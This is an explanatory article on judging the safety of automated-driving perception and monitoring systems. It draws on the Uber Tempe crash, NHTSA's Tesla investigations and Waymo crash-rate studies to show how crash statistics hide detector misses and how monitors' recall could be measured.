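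Accident and fire scenes often combine smoke, flares and closed lanes. NHTSA has stated that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". Its investigation of Tesla's older Autopilot system began in 2021 with 11 crashes at scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but Digital Trends reported that investigators hadn't confirmed this. Even if FSD was active, the crash alone doesn't show whether the software missed the police car or detected it and failed to stop.

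In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, found that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 s before the impact and its lidar soon afterwards. Without a detailed log, the crash would have looked like a failure to detect a pedestrian. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², it could have stopped before reaching her if an alarm had come at least 2.1 s before the impact.

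Uber's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she was moving steadily into the car's path. It also didn't allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. When it detected that a collision was imminent, 1.2 s before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, because Uber's engineers had added a delay to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

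In Tempe, a monitor could have raised an alarm in time if it had checked whether a detected object kept a stable class or whether anything lay within the stopping distance, but probably not if it had only checked whether something was missing from the list. Even a good alarm can be acted on late, though. The engineers trusted their system's warnings so little that they made the car wait one second before acting on them.

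### Good crash rates and unmeasured misses

Recalls and investigations document failures, so they are weak evidence of how safe a fleet is overall. Judging overall safety requires crash rates per mile and a comparison with human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

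The researchers work for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage. That is a reason for caution, but the study was peer-reviewed, and outsiders can check much of it because the robotaxi crash data come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The figures for human drivers are probably less certain, because many minor crashes never reach the police and the researchers had to use an estimate to correct for this. The figures for serious injuries depend less on that correction.

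A reduction of this size is strong evidence that the whole system, including its sensors, maps, planner and cautious driving, injures fewer people than human drivers do in those cities. It is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving over this distance would result in about 0.6 deaths on average, which is far too few for the statistical comparison described earlier.

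Like an overall miss rate, a crash rate can hide a detector's complete failure on a rare kind of object. Suppose human drivers would have caused 400 injury crashes over some distance and a robotaxi fleet has 80, a reduction of 80%. If the fleet's detector never detects a person lying on the road, and this causes two of the 80 crashes, the reduction without the defect would be 80.5%. The fleet's crash count could vary by about 17 in either direction by chance, so nobody could notice the defect from the crash rate.

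If one miss in 50 leads to a collision, those two crashes would mean that the detector missed about 100 people on the road. The other 98 would have escaped because they were in another lane or the car happened to turn off, so they wouldn't appear in crash statistics. Some misses do no harm because other drivers brake or swerve, and the robotaxi's trip is still counted as safe.

The crash rate also depends on where and when the company lets its cars drive. Suspending service in dense fog may be the safest decision, but it leaves almost no fog driving in the record, so the low crash rate can't support a claim about the conditions in which misses are most likely. The mileage also combines many software versions, and cars using a detector released last month drove very little of it.

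### What never enters the record

Crash reports leave out most of the cases that one needs to grade a monitor. If Tesla's monitor warns of fog and the driver takes over, nobody files a report with NHTSA. The agency hears about the monitor mainly when it has failed. Consider two invented monitors, and assume that drivers always respond to a timely warning and avoid nine out of ten crashes without one:

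| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous episodes | 9,000 | 90 |
| Timely warnings | 8,910 | 0 |
| Episodes without a warning | 90 | 90 |
| Crashes that the driver avoided without a warning | 81 | 81 |
| Crashes | 9 | 9 |

The nine Tesla crashes show that the company's monitor can fail in ordinary glare and dust, but not how often it fails. A monitor with 99% recall and one with no recall could each produce nine crash reports without a timely alarm, if the first faced far more dangerous episodes. Nobody outside the company has published the number of dangerous episodes Tesla's monitor faced. Crash reports also leave out false alarms, unless the car brakes needlessly and another vehicle hits it from behind.

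Human supervision hides misses in the same way. An FSD driver who brakes for a pedestrian may not know whether the software had detected the person and would have braked a moment later. Drivers who remember getting no warning are mostly those who crashed. Newsday (2026) reports that in NHTSA's separate investigation of traffic violations by FSD, many drivers involved in accidents said the car gave no warning before behaving erratically. Drivers who received a warning and avoided an accident had no reason to contact the agency.

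Even crashes can be reported late or not at all. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 about seven months after it happened. NHTSA opened an audit (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025) because it had found numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had occurred several months or more earlier. A company may report late without concealing anything, because it may need time to learn of a crash or to match it with the car's data. But counts of recent crashes will be too low while reports are still arriving.

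Differences in reporting also make companies hard to compare. A robotaxi company can examine sensor recordings after every bump, whereas a carmaker with millions of privately owned cars may receive data only after a severe impact. The company that records more will then appear to have more crashes. Media attention can have the opposite effect and make a carmaker's crashes seem more common, because a Tesla that hits a police car is more likely to make the news than an ordinary car that does the same.

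Companies could measure misses directly by having people label random stretches of ordinary driving, including stretches in which nothing happened. A method that takes less work, similar to the performance indicators in UL 4600, is to search the logs for objects that the detector first reported too close to the car. If a cyclist was in plain view at 40 m and the detector first reported her at 12 m, the log contains a miss even though the trip ended safely. Engineers can then check whether the monitor raised an alarm during those 28 m. This search finds only objects that the detector eventually reported, so it would not count a cyclist whom the detector never reported and the car passed without touching.
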